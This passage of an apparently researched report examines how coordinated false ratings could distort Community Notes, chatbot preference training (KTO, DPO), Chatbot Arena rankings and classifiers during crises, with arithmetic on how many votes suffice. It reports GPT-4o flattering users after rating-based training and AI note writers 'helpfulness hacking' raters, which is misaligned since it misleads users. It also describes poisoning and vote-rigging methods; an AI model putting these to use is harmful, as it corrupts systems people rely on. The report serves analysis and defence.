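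Notes seem to reduce sharing once they appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which reposts fell by 46% after a post received a note. But a note that arrives after two days can't affect the sharing that has already happened.

Much of the delay comes from a shortage of ratings. Of the notes still waiting for a decision in June 2026, 54% had fewer than ten ratings, so they had almost no chance of publication whatever their quality. A war probably makes this worse, because people propose more notes at once and the camps may find less to agree on. The weighting method that Goyal and colleagues propose could help, since it matched the current model's accuracy with 26% to 40% fewer ratings.

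### AI note writers trained on ratings

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, June 2025) proposed letting AI models write notes while only people rated them. The ratings would also train the models. A reward model would predict how different kinds of contributor would rate a draft, and software would combine the predictions into an expected note term. The AI writer would learn to produce notes for which this term is high.

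In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, by contrast, the reward was the chance that a user would like an answer. Under the proposal, a draft that delighted one camp and annoyed the other would receive a low reward. However, a reward model trained on accounts with misleading histories would also learn their false agreement.

Li and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, also warned of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write notes that persuade raters but are wrong. Bridging doesn't prevent this, because both camps can believe the same well-written mistake. This is especially likely early in a war, when there may be few reliable sources to check a note against.

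X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. Outside developers can build their own, but X runs the largest, called the Community Writer. It uses two versions of Grok, X's language model, one of which X has trained further on Community Notes data to write notes people will find helpful. Miller and colleagues, who work for X, don't say whether this training used the reward that Li and colleagues proposed. Other models trained on Community Notes data choose which posts deserve a note, reject weak drafts and delete notes that are unlikely to succeed.

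In June 2026, the AI Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that X published, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. Among posts with a Helpful note, 42% had no note from a human writer, though human contributors still decide which notes appear.

The AI writers also do better in independent figures. From September 2025 to March 2026, X published 18.0% of their notes, compared with 8.9% of notes written by people, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. But the median time to a verdict was about six hours for both. Although software can write a note within minutes of a post, people still have to rate it.

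The Community Writer also reacts to ratings without any retraining. It checks the ratings on its own notes every minute, and can delete a note after three or four ratings if its model predicts with high confidence that the note will fail. Another filter compares each new draft with the 100 most recent successful notes and the 100 most recent notes that raters rejected or the software deleted. A group that quickly rated down several AI notes about one massacre might therefore cause the software to delete them and then reject similar drafts before anyone saw them. The deletion model considers raters' viewpoints, which should make a one-sided attack harder. This risk is inferred from the published design, since Miller and colleagues measured the system in normal use and not under attack.

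Renée DiResta, a researcher who built an AI note writer for the 2026 US midterm elections, reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes. X also forbids outside developers to train foundation models on its content. If a campaign distorts the ratings, the resulting errors could therefore affect a large share of published notes through one company's models.

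In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, which let contributors influence the AI's text more directly. Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok may revise it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions produced by early May. The revisions generally improved the notes, but X published only 1.8% of collaborative notes, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. Half of the collaborative notes attracted five raters or fewer, and these raters were more polarised than raters of other notes.

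Grok adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a source but only 1.2% of those that expressed a moral judgment. This is sensible editing and makes the system hard to influence with slogans. A campaign would do better to present its claims as factual corrections. De and colleagues found that almost half of all suggestions contained nothing independently verifiable.

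## How ratings given to chatbots change a model

Anyone can download the ratings behind Community Notes and recompute the scores, but the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of a chatbot's answers are private, and so is the training that uses them. Researchers have therefore had to study false ratings using small models they train themselves or copies of a public leaderboard where people vote on chatbots.

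### What a developer gets from a rating

When a user rates a chatbot's answer, the developer receives the prompt, the answer and a label of good or bad, but not the reason for the rating. Someone who presses thumbs-down under an answer about a siege may have spotted a wrong date, disliked the tone or wanted the other side blamed, and training treats all of these ratings alike.

The developer can train a reward model on these records or train the chatbot on them directly. The best-known direct methods are KTO and DPO. OpenAI describes using rewards for ChatGPT, so it may never use either method on ChatGPT's ratings. The two methods are still relevant because their formulas show what a single rating does, and the main experiment on false ratings used both.

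### KTO, for single ratings

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, needs only a good-or-bad label for each answer. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. It starts by measuring how much training has changed the probability of an answer:

r(x, y) = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

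Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and log is the natural logarithm. π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x. π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model, a frozen copy from before the tuning. The two models start out identical, so r starts at zero. It rises if training makes the answer more likely and falls if training makes it less likely.

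KTO compares r with a reference point, z₀. This is the average of r over the answers that the model in training would itself write, known as the KL divergence between the two models. Developers use a rough estimate of it, because generating enough answers would be slow. The value of a rated answer is then

v(x, y) = λ_D × σ(β × [r(x, y) − z₀]) after a thumbs-up

v(x, y) = λ_U × σ(β × [z₀ − r(x, y)]) after a thumbs-down

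and the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible is

KTO loss = average over all rated answers of [λ_y − v(x, y)]

The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant β sets how quickly the value levels off. λ_D and λ_U are the weights of desirable and undesirable answers, and λ_y is the one that applies to answer y. Lowering the loss requires making upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely.

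Suppose both weights are 1, β is 0.1 and z₀ is 0. An upvoted answer starts with a loss of 1 − σ(0) = 0.5. If training raises r to 10, the loss falls to 1 − σ(1) = 0.27. The answer is then about 22,000 times as likely as before, but it may still be improbable, because any particular long answer has a very low probability to begin with.

A rating changes the model most when r is close to z₀. If r is 50 below z₀, a thumbs-up has only about 3% of its maximum effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as a partial protection against mislabelled examples, since a rating that the rest of the data strongly contradicts has little effect on the model. One prankster who upvotes nonsense would probably change little. But a campaign's ratings support each other, and on an obscure subject there may be no others to contradict them.

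The weights can also help a campaign. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting them so that the desirable examples together count for 1 to 1.5 times as much as the undesirable ones combined. If a dataset has one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-downs, each thumbs-up counts 10 to 15 times as much as a thumbs-down. This is a sensible way to balance lopsided data, but it gives more influence per click to whoever supplies the scarcer kind of rating.

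A method like this is useful to developers because single ratings are cheaper and more plentiful than careful comparisons. KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. With one 7-billion-parameter model, it still beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable examples.

### DPO, for pairs of answers

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on examples that each contain a prompt (x), the answer somebody preferred (y_w) and the answer they rejected (y_l), where w and l stand for "win" and "lose". A chatbot can collect such preferences by showing two answers side by side and asking which is better.

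Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for contests between two items. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward R, and that the chance of people preferring one answer depends on the difference:

probability of preferring y_w to y_l = σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l))

Preference tuning usually aims for a high average reward while subtracting a penalty, β times the KL divergence, for moving away from the reference model. For the model that does this best,

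R(x, y) = β × r(x, y) + β × log Z(x)

where Z(x) is a number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers to x add up to 1. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when one reward is subtracted from the other. This removes the need for a separate reward model, and the chatbot can learn directly from

DPO loss = − average over all pairs of log σ(β × [r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)])

The symbols r, σ and log mean the same as in KTO, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference copy. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the update is proportional to σ(β × [r(x, y_l) − r(x, y_w)]), which starts at 0.5 and approaches 1 if training has favoured the rejected answer. DPO therefore makes its largest updates on pairs that the model ranks contrary to their labels, including dishonestly labelled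 ones, whereas KTO's updates on such examples shrink.

A theorem by Ethayarajh and colleagues covers raters who disagree about the same two answers. If a share p of them prefers answer A, the ideal DPO solution multiplies the model's original odds of giving A instead of B by

(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

With β at 0.1 and 60% of the raters choosing A, the odds of the model giving A rather than B rise by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the model originally gave A once for every 50 times it gave B, A would become the more common answer. If everybody chose A, the formula would set no limit on the increase, and its size would depend on when the developer stopped training. Real training doesn't reach this ideal, and what a model learns from other prompts also affects the result. But the formula uses the share among people who rated those two answers, which a campaign can dominate much more easily than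 a chatbot's ratings as a whole.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI used ratings twice in the April 2025 GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. It first used them as an extra reward in training. Before the general release, it gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at the same kind of feedback, and those users seemed to like it. Ratings were a poor check on a model trained on ratings, because flattery gets good ratings in both training and testing.

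OpenAI's other evaluations also gave good results, but none run before release specifically measured flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later described as the wrong call. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

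This is good evidence that ordinary ratings can help change the behaviour of a chatbot that 500 million people used each week at the time. It is much weaker evidence of how much the ratings contributed, because the update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and newer data.

Companies may not correct political manipulation as quickly as OpenAI corrected the flattery. Flattery can affect almost any conversation, so OpenAI had millions of chances to notice it. If the model had changed only its answers about one disputed border, few users would have seen the difference, and some of them would have approved of it.

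OpenAI kept using ratings after the episode. It wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would change how it collects and uses feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also planned to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block its release. OpenAI did not mention checks for coordinated ratings in either of its accounts of the episode.

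OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies let them train on rated conversations. Anyone estimating the risk of manipulation would need to know how much one rating counts, but outsiders can't find that in the policies.

### False ratings in the laboratory

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by researchers at MIT, tested whether a user could plant a false claim in a model by rating its answers. The attacker could write prompts and rate the replies but couldn't write the replies. The attacker therefore used prompts that made the model produce the false claim some of the time, then upvoted the false claim and downvoted the correct answer.

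The researchers simulated the resulting records and mixed them with ordinary feedback from a public dataset. They then trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open 7-billion-parameter model, mainly with KTO. In the basic set-up, they poisoned 200 of the 2,000 training examples. The attacks concerned an invented animal, false financial news, and code that skips a security check when connecting to a website.

| What the attacker upvoted | Poisoned and clean examples | Test | Poisoned answers after training |
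| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented animal | 200 and 1,800 | Multiple choice | 51% or 65%, up from 5% |
| False financial news | 200 and 1,800 | Multiple choice | 80.7%, up from 34% |
| False financial news | 100 and 10,000 | Multiple choice | 73%, up from 34% |
| Insecure code | 200 and 1,800 | Multiple choice | 53% |
| Insecure code | 200 and 1,800 | Open-ended | 60% |
| Invented animal, trained with DPO | 200 and 1,800 | Multiple choice | 11% |
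| Invented animal, trained with DPO | 200 and 1,800 | Open-ended | 5% |

For the invented animal, the attack reached 65% when the attacker's prompts included the question the attacker was targeting, and 51% when they didn't. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who checked only standard benchmarks would not have noticed the attack.

The financial news result suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the false ratings all shift the model in one direction, while clean ratings are mostly about other things and don't counteract the shift. Souly and colleagues found something similar for planted documents. If the pattern holds at every scale, a developer can't protect a model just by collecting more honest ratings.

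But the study tested at most 100 clean examples for each poisoned one. Meta's experiment with hearts used a million examples, so 100 false ratings would have made up only one in 10,000. Honest users might also rate answers on the same subject as the campaign, and their ratings would counteract the false ones. The study's clean data came from a general collection of prompts, which probably contained little about imaginary animals.

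The multiple-choice tests also make the attack look stronger than it would be in a conversation. Each question had two options, so guessing would produce a wrong answer half the time. At 51%, the model no longer preferred the truth about the animal, but it barely preferred the falsehood. The model was already unreliable on financial news, where it started at 34%.

When the researchers asked open-ended questions, as real users do, the false claims mostly disappeared. With datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, 10% to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to what it had learned before the tuning. It repeated the false claims only in a preliminary experiment with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, where they appeared in 16% of its answers. Commercial developers are unlikely to train on a set of ratings if half of them come from one campaign.

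Hillel and colleagues describe the DPO results as comparable to those with KTO, which is hard to accept when a rate of 11% is closer to the original 5% than to 51%, let alone 65%. They show convincingly that the attack works with KTO, but not that it works equally well with any kind of preference tuning. They also did not test a commercial training system, and companies may filter out strange prompts, repeated ratings or suspicious accounts before training. GPT-5 produced the unwanted statement 43% of the time when given their prompts, so a commercial model can supply an answer for an attacker to upvote, but nobody then trained GPT-5 on the ratings.

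Insecure code was the exception in the open-ended tests. The model could already write code this way, so the ratings only had to make it more common, whereas a claim about an invented animal had to replace the model's existing answer. Political slant may be more like the insecure code. A model can already use several names for a disputed territory and quote either side's casualty figures first, so ratings could change how often it makes each choice without teaching it anything new. Hillel and colleagues didn't test this, but shifting those choices seems a more realistic aim for a campaign than getting a model to say that a famous battle never happened.

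Uncertain news could also make the attack easier. For comparison, the researchers put false answers to plain questions directly into the training data, which an ordinary user couldn't do, and the model gave the false answer to 93% of open-ended questions. Much of the simulated user's difficulty evidently came from having to use unusual prompts. In a war, a chatbot may contradict itself without one, as Mistral Large did about the village of Volnoye. A group could ask the plain question repeatedly and upvote the answer it liked. No one appears to have measured how well this would work.

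### Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two models and votes for the better one before the site reveals the models' names. It ranks the models with the Bradley-Terry formula, using one score per model instead of one per answer. The votes don't automatically train anything, but developers care about the rankings. Arena has also published more than 100,000 of the votes with their conversations, which anyone can use to train a reward model.

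*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes how easily people can get around the anonymity meant to stop them from voting for a favourite model. With a well-chosen prompt, a simple program could identify a particular model from the words in its answer with over 95% accuracy. The researchers then added false votes to an offline copy of the leaderboard containing about 1.7 million real votes.

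Raising the model in fifth place to fourth took 322 votes, and raising it to first took 3,127. To reach first place, the attacker would have to enter about 206,000 prompts, because the site picks models more or less at random and the target model appears only about once in 66 attempts. Models near the bottom had fewer votes and were easier to move, and one climbed four places with 381 votes.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker can waste fewer prompts by also voting when the favoured model does not appear. The site calculates all the scores together, so a vote on two other models can help the favourite, for instance by lowering a rival just above it. In an idealised simulation with 20,000 new votes, this method raised models by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only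 if the favourite appeared. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, where the attacker sometimes misidentified them, the average gain was three to five places.

Adding 100,000 votes from honest users reduced the attacker's gain by only about one place. When Min and colleagues discarded votes that contradicted a model's record, the attack still gained at least six places. They could detect many dishonest voters by their unusual preferences, but an attacker who voted normally about 20% of the time mostly escaped detection.

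Both groups warned the site in August and September 2024, before publishing. Chatbot Arena already limited how often people could vote and looked for bots and suspicious users. It worked with the first group on further defences and was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test to keep out bots. The researchers estimated that an attack would cost about $440 without any defences and substantially more with them, though they expected a rich attacker could always hire real people to vote.

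The site said at the time that it knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard. An anonymous poster has claimed to have rigged votes there to win bets on the rankings. The site replied that its protections would have filtered out such votes, and the public evidence doesn't show who was right. Under a policy updated in April 2026, Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a publicly released model. This minimum makes a new score more stable, but the simulations suggest that a few hundred dishonest votes could still affect it.

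Newer research finds that Arena-style rankings remain vulnerable. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used the published votes on 55 models to show that an attacker who controlled under 2% of the votes could often move a model up two or three places. A combination of methods moved one model by as many as 45 places. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first. They chose the most influential votes to remove, so a campaign that added votes without such a search would need more.

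One method Fleisig and colleagues tested requires no dishonest votes. A group writes all its prompts in a language that its favourite model handles well, then votes for whichever answer is better. In the simulations, this could raise a model's rank considerably. A crisis could have the same effect by accident. If thousands of people started asking about a war in Ukrainian, models that are good at Ukrainian would rise even if every vote were sincere. The ranking would then reflect the preferences of a different group of users than it did the month before, and a filter for dishonest voters wouldn't detect the change.

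These studies concern the ranking of whole models, so they don't show that votes could change what a model says about a war. But they give a better idea than the Zephyr experiments of what happens when false feedback competes with a very large amount of real feedback.

### What users know that a model doesn't

A developer could avoid these attacks by ignoring users' feedback. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured some of what the developer would lose by doing so. They took 1,000 critical comments that people had written during real conversations with chatbots, such as corrections or complaints that an answer was wrong. They had AI models revise each criticised answer, once with the user's comment and once without it.

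With the comment, the stronger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases, compared with 70% without it. A smaller model fixed it in 53% of cases with the comment and 26% without. The researchers also ran a cleaner test on 2,000 answers in which they had inserted the errors themselves, so they knew what a correct revision looked like. The stronger model fixed 95.6% of these with simulated feedback and 86.3% without. The smaller model fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without.

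An AI judge often failed to recognise the improvement. In real conversations where only the revision that used the comment had fixed the problem, the judge preferred the fixed answer only 34% of the time when the stronger model wrote the revisions. A developer who replaced users' feedback with an AI model's judgments could lose many corrections without noticing.

These results come from revising single answers, and training a model on the feedback might help less. The comments also contained more information than a thumbs-down, which doesn't identify what to fix. The researchers first removed about half of the feedback because it applied only to the person who gave it, such as a comment from someone who wanted a vegan recipe but hadn't asked for one.

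For real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues often had no independent way to find the right answer, so they counted a problem as fixed if the revision did what the user had asked for. This weakness matters for campaigns because a revision that adopted a user's false claim, such as that the other side had shelled a hospital, could count as a fix. Human reviewers also agreed only weakly with the AI judge about whether these problems had been fixed. The test with inserted errors also found a clear benefit, and it doesn't have the weakness of counting a false claim as a fix because the user asked for it.

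Feedback is probably most useful when events are moving fast. A resident may know that a bridge closed this morning or that a shelter has moved, and checking by another model would not reveal this. But such claims are also the hardest for a developer to verify, so a false correction from a campaign would look much like a true one from a resident.

### No documented campaign

No publicly documented campaign has targeted a chatbot's ratings during a war or international crisis. Perhaps nobody has seriously tried. A hired operator can show a client a trending hashtag or a post with thousands of likes the same day, but false ratings produce nothing to show, and any effect they have arrives with a later version of the model. Operators who want to influence chatbots can instead publish web pages, which may appear in search-based answers within days.

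Outsiders could also easily miss such a campaign. A like or a one-star review is public, but only the company and the person who gave a thumbs-up can see it. Researchers can ask a chatbot the same questions before and after an update, as NewsGuard and others have done. They might find that its answers had shifted, but they couldn't tell whether the cause was ratings, new text in the training data or a decision by the developer.

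A large campaign would be easier to notice than a small one. To recruit thousands of volunteers, organisers would have to publish instructions, probably on Telegram or an app like Words of Iron, where journalists and researchers could read them. A few paid workers with a hundred accounts would need no public appeal. The laboratory results suggest that such a group could supply enough ratings to affect a small model, but not that its ratings would get past a commercial developer's filters.

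Developers are in a better position to detect manipulation, but they may also have trouble. Anthropic detaches rated conversations from users' identities before storing them, which protects people who discuss sensitive subjects. This would also make it harder to discover a year later that, for example, the same forty accounts had rated every answer about one massacre, unless the company had checked for such patterns when the ratings came in.

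## How large a coordinated group must be

Whether a hundred accounts can change an outcome depends mainly on how many other people vote and how the system combines the votes. For averages and majorities, the answer takes only simple arithmetic. Researchers have proved some guarantees for trained models, but they rely on assumptions much simpler than the conditions of real training.

### Means and medians

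Suppose *n* honest ratings have a mean of *m*, and a campaign adds *c* ratings of *r*. The coordinated share is s = c/(n + c), and the new mean is

(1 − s) × m + s × r = m + s × (r − m)

If the gap between the campaign's rating and the old mean has size G, moving the mean by a distance D takes

c = n × D / (G − D)

The restaurant in the earlier example had 400 reviews and a 4.5-star average. Lowering that average by half a star takes 400 × 0.5 / (3.5 − 0.5), or about 67, one-star reviews. With 4,000 earlier reviews, it would take about 667.

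The median depends on how the honest ratings are spread out. Suppose the restaurant's 400 reviews consist of 280 fives, 80 fours, 20 threes and 20 ones.

| One-star reviews added | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 161 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 361 | 2.8 | 1 |

A campaign needs at least half of all ratings to move the median outside the range of honest ratings. This protection matters most for quantities with no upper limit. If 99 people watch a video for three minutes and a fake account reports 10,000 minutes, the mean rises to about 103 minutes while the median stays at three.

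But the median gives little protection when honest people are sharply divided, as they tend to be during wars. If 201 people give five stars and 199 give one, three more one-star ratings lower the median from 5 to 1, while the mean barely changes.

### Choosing between two answers

Suppose 50 honest raters compare two chatbot answers about a battle, and 70% prefer answer A. The vote is 35 to 15, so 20 coordinated votes for B produce a tie and one more reverses the result. In general, a tie takes *n* × (2*p* − 1) coordinated votes, where *n* is the number of honest raters and *p* is the share who prefer A. If 55% of the 50 raters preferred A, five votes would be enough for a tie.

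A reward model based on the Bradley-Terry formula reverses its order at the same point. If the model can fit this pair freely, its scores R_A and R_B reproduce the observed vote share, which gives

R_A − R_B = log (votes for A / votes for B)

The last column below gives the factor by which ideal DPO training, with β set to 0.1, multiplies the chatbot's original odds of writing A instead of B. It uses the result by Ethayarajh and colleagues.

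| Votes added for B | Votes for A and B | Score difference | Factor for A's odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 35 and 15 | 0.85 | about 4,800 |
| 10 | 35 and 25 | 0.34 | 29 |
| 20 | 35 and 35 | 0 | 1 |
| 21 | 35 and 36 | −0.03 | 0.75 |

The ten votes in the second row remove most of the push towards A even though A still wins, so a campaign can have a large effect without winning the vote. Real reward models also learn from other prompts and can't fit every pair exactly, so these figures illustrate the formula and don't predict what would happen to ChatGPT.

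If 5,000 honest votes were split 3,500 to 1,500, adding the same 20 votes to the losing side would reduce the score difference only from 0.85 to 0.83. A tie would require 2,000 added votes. Subjects that have just emerged in a crisis, with perhaps a few dozen ratings, are therefore the most exposed to manipulation.

An attacker who can change existing votes needs half as many as one who can only add new votes, because each change takes a vote from one option and gives it to the other. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) proves that, for this kind of attack on DPO, the number of changed labels must grow at least in proportion to the size of the intended change in training. Ordinary users can't change other people's ratings, but a dishonest contractor might be able to.

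With three or more answers, a group may be able to change the winner without casting false votes. Fleisig and colleagues point out that Bradley-Terry scores implicitly follow the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it. Suppose 30 people prefer A to B and 20 prefer B to A. Someone adds C, a slightly worse copy of B. If the 30 rank the answers A, B, C and the 20 rank them B, C, A, A gets 60 points and B gets 70. B now wins, although 30 of the 50 people still prefer A.

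### Algorithmic collective action

A trained model generalises, so a group can also change how the model treats examples that nobody in the group wrote. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) studied how large such a group must be. They had gig workers in mind, but the mathematics applies equally to propagandists.

In their model, a company trains a classifier *f* on examples with features *x*, such as the text of a post, and a label *y*, such as "trustworthy". A fraction α of the contributors belong to the group. Each member adds an agreed signal to the features, which turns x into g(x), and attaches a target label, y*. The group's success is the chance that the trained classifier gives the target label to an ordinary example after someone adds the signal to it:

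S(α) = probability that f(g(x)) = y*

The critical mass is the smallest α that reaches a chosen level of success. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the main result in its simplest form:

S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α)/α] × ξ

Here ξ is the fraction of ordinary examples that already contain the signal. The result assumes that the company finds the best possible classifier for the combined data, that members can choose the labels on their examples, and that those examples were typical of the population before members changed them. If one ordinary post in a thousand contains the signal, the formula guarantees at least 90% success to a group that supplies 1% of all examples. If one in five contains it, the group must supply about two thirds of all examples for the same guarantee.

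Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, state a fuller version that allows for an imperfect classifier:

S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α)/α] × ξ × [(1 − ε)Δ + ε] / (1 − 2ε)

The constant ε measures how far the classifier is from the best possible one. Δ is the largest lead that another label has over the target label among ordinary examples with the signal. If people already tend to attach the target label to such examples, Δ is small, so a smaller group is enough.

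Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform. They trained a small language model to predict each person's skills and had the simulated group insert an unusual dash every 20 words. When members could also change the skill labels, the group reliably controlled the model's predictions with less than 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. When they could change only the text, they needed about 10% of the résumés that already had the target skill, and they still couldn't reliably make that skill the model's top prediction.

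Longer training made the model easier to control, as the theory predicts. Randomising some of the labels also helped the group that changed only text, because the honest data then contradicted it less consistently. Hurried moderators might have a similar effect in the first days of a war, if they label similar posts differently.

A political campaign would usually need a much larger group than the 125 résumés in this result. The group controlled predictions only for résumés with the dash, which almost nobody else used. A propagandist usually wants to change how a system treats posts by people who have never heard of the campaign, and those people write in ordinary words. Common words have a high ξ, which raises the number of participants needed. The result also assumes that participants are a random sample of users, which wartime volunteers are not.

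In *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) found that a group's guaranteed success rises in steps. Each version of the signal has its own resistance, which depends on how often the group uses it and how strongly the honest data favours another label. A slightly larger group may therefore do no better unless it can overcome the next version's resistance. They also found that absolute size matters, because a larger group can pool more data to work out which changes will succeed, so a group of 1% may do better on a large platform than on a small one.

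Privacy protections can make a coordinated group less effective even if the company isn't trying to stop a campaign. In *Crowding Out the Noise*, Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025) found that training with differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect the model and adds random noise, reduced the success of coordinated groups. The method makes no exception for groups with a good cause.

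### Rival groups and careless members

Most of this theory first assumed one perfectly coordinated group, but wars have at least two sides. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) repeated the résumé experiment with two groups. In one case, each group had nearly 100% success when it acted alone, but success could fall to about 25% when both acted at the same time.

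The groups wanted different job labels and inserted different characters, so they had no obvious reason to clash. But the software that converted text into tokens treated the two characters as the same. Without access to the model, neither group could easily have predicted this. In simulations of a film recommender, lowering films' positions also seemed easier than raising them, probably because a film can drop out of the top ten more easily than it can enter.

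*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantees to any number of groups. For each version of the signal, a group's examples compete with honest examples and with those of other groups. Two groups that attach the same label to the same slogan effectively combine their numbers. If two groups of equal size use the slogan equally often but attach opposite labels, their contributions cancel and the honest data determines the outcome. A platform shouldn't rely on this cancellation, because opposing campaigns may differ in size or use different slogans.

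Volunteers also make mistakes. The experiments in *Sync or Sink* had some members insert the wrong character or put the right one in the wrong place, which sometimes reduced success from nearly 100% to under 60%. A group with 0.25% of the data and a 10% error rate did better than one with 0.5% and a 40% error rate. This gives organisers another reason to supply ready-made text, as Words of Iron did.

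### When the count matters more than the share

Some attacks need a roughly fixed number of examples, and others need a fixed share of the data. The difference depends on whether honest data pulls the model the other way on the same inputs. The simple formula by Hardt and colleagues shows why, because (1 − α)/α is just the number of ordinary examples per campaign example. The guarantee is therefore

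S ≥ 1 − (ordinary examples with the signal / campaign examples)

The total amount of ordinary data doesn't affect how large the campaign must be unless some ordinary examples contain the signal. In that case, those examples become more numerous as the dataset grows, and the campaign has to grow with them. The formula can overestimate the size needed, because with a single fixed phrase and an ideal classifier, the campaign only has to outnumber the honest examples containing that phrase, as in the choice between answers A and B.

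The number of poisoned examples seemed to matter more than their share in both the gibberish experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) and the false ratings in *LLM Hypnosis*. In theory a single example would be enough if no others contradicted it, but a real model needs repeated examples to learn the pattern.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, tested the opposite case, in which the training data includes true statements that directly contradict the false ones. They further trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 facts, such as whether the capital of France is Paris or Marseille, and varied the proportion that were false.

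| False statements in the further training | False answers afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or more | Over 55% |

Even when half of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer at most about a third of the time, perhaps because they had already learned the facts. The extra training consisted only of these statements. In ordinary training, a campaign would have trouble supplying half of everything written about Paris, but it might supply half of what exists about a village that was little known outside its region until a week ago.

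Adding clean data can make an attack stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the original model trained only on them never answered in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

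The researchers suggest that the additional lists help the model identify the cause. In the first 5,000 examples, "Michael" and the number task always appear together, so those examples don't tie the hidden influence to the name in particular. The other lists contain the task without the name, which leaves the name as the explanation. They don't counteract the attack because none of them mentions Michael.

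The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. In a related experiment, training a model on 600 examples with archaic bird names and 20,000 with modern ones made it adopt a 19th-century persona in 77% of its answers to Michael. With 100 archaic examples and the same total amount of data, the rate was about 8%. These experiments used small models and artificial data, but they suggest that a developer worried about ratings of one disputed town should collect more honest ratings about that town, since ratings on other subjects may not help.

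### Rules that discourage false votes

Raters who know how a system combines their votes may have a reason to exaggerate. Someone who thinks a restaurant deserves three stars can lower its mean rating further by giving it one star. If the median is four, though, changing that rating from three to one does not affect the median. In simple settings like this, the median is strategyproof, meaning nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences.

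*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that existing methods for combining different people's preferences lack this property. One of its examples has two raters, and we can illustrate it with two answers about a war. Answer A covers both sides' losses and is worth 0.5 to each rater. Answer B covers only one side's losses and is worth 0.75 to the first rater and nothing to the second. A has the higher total, 1 against 0.75, so the system chooses it if both raters report honestly.

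Now the first rater, who doesn't mind coverage of the other side, pretends to dislike it. That rater's reported value for A falls to zero, which lowers A's total to 0.5, so the system chooses B, which the first rater prefers.

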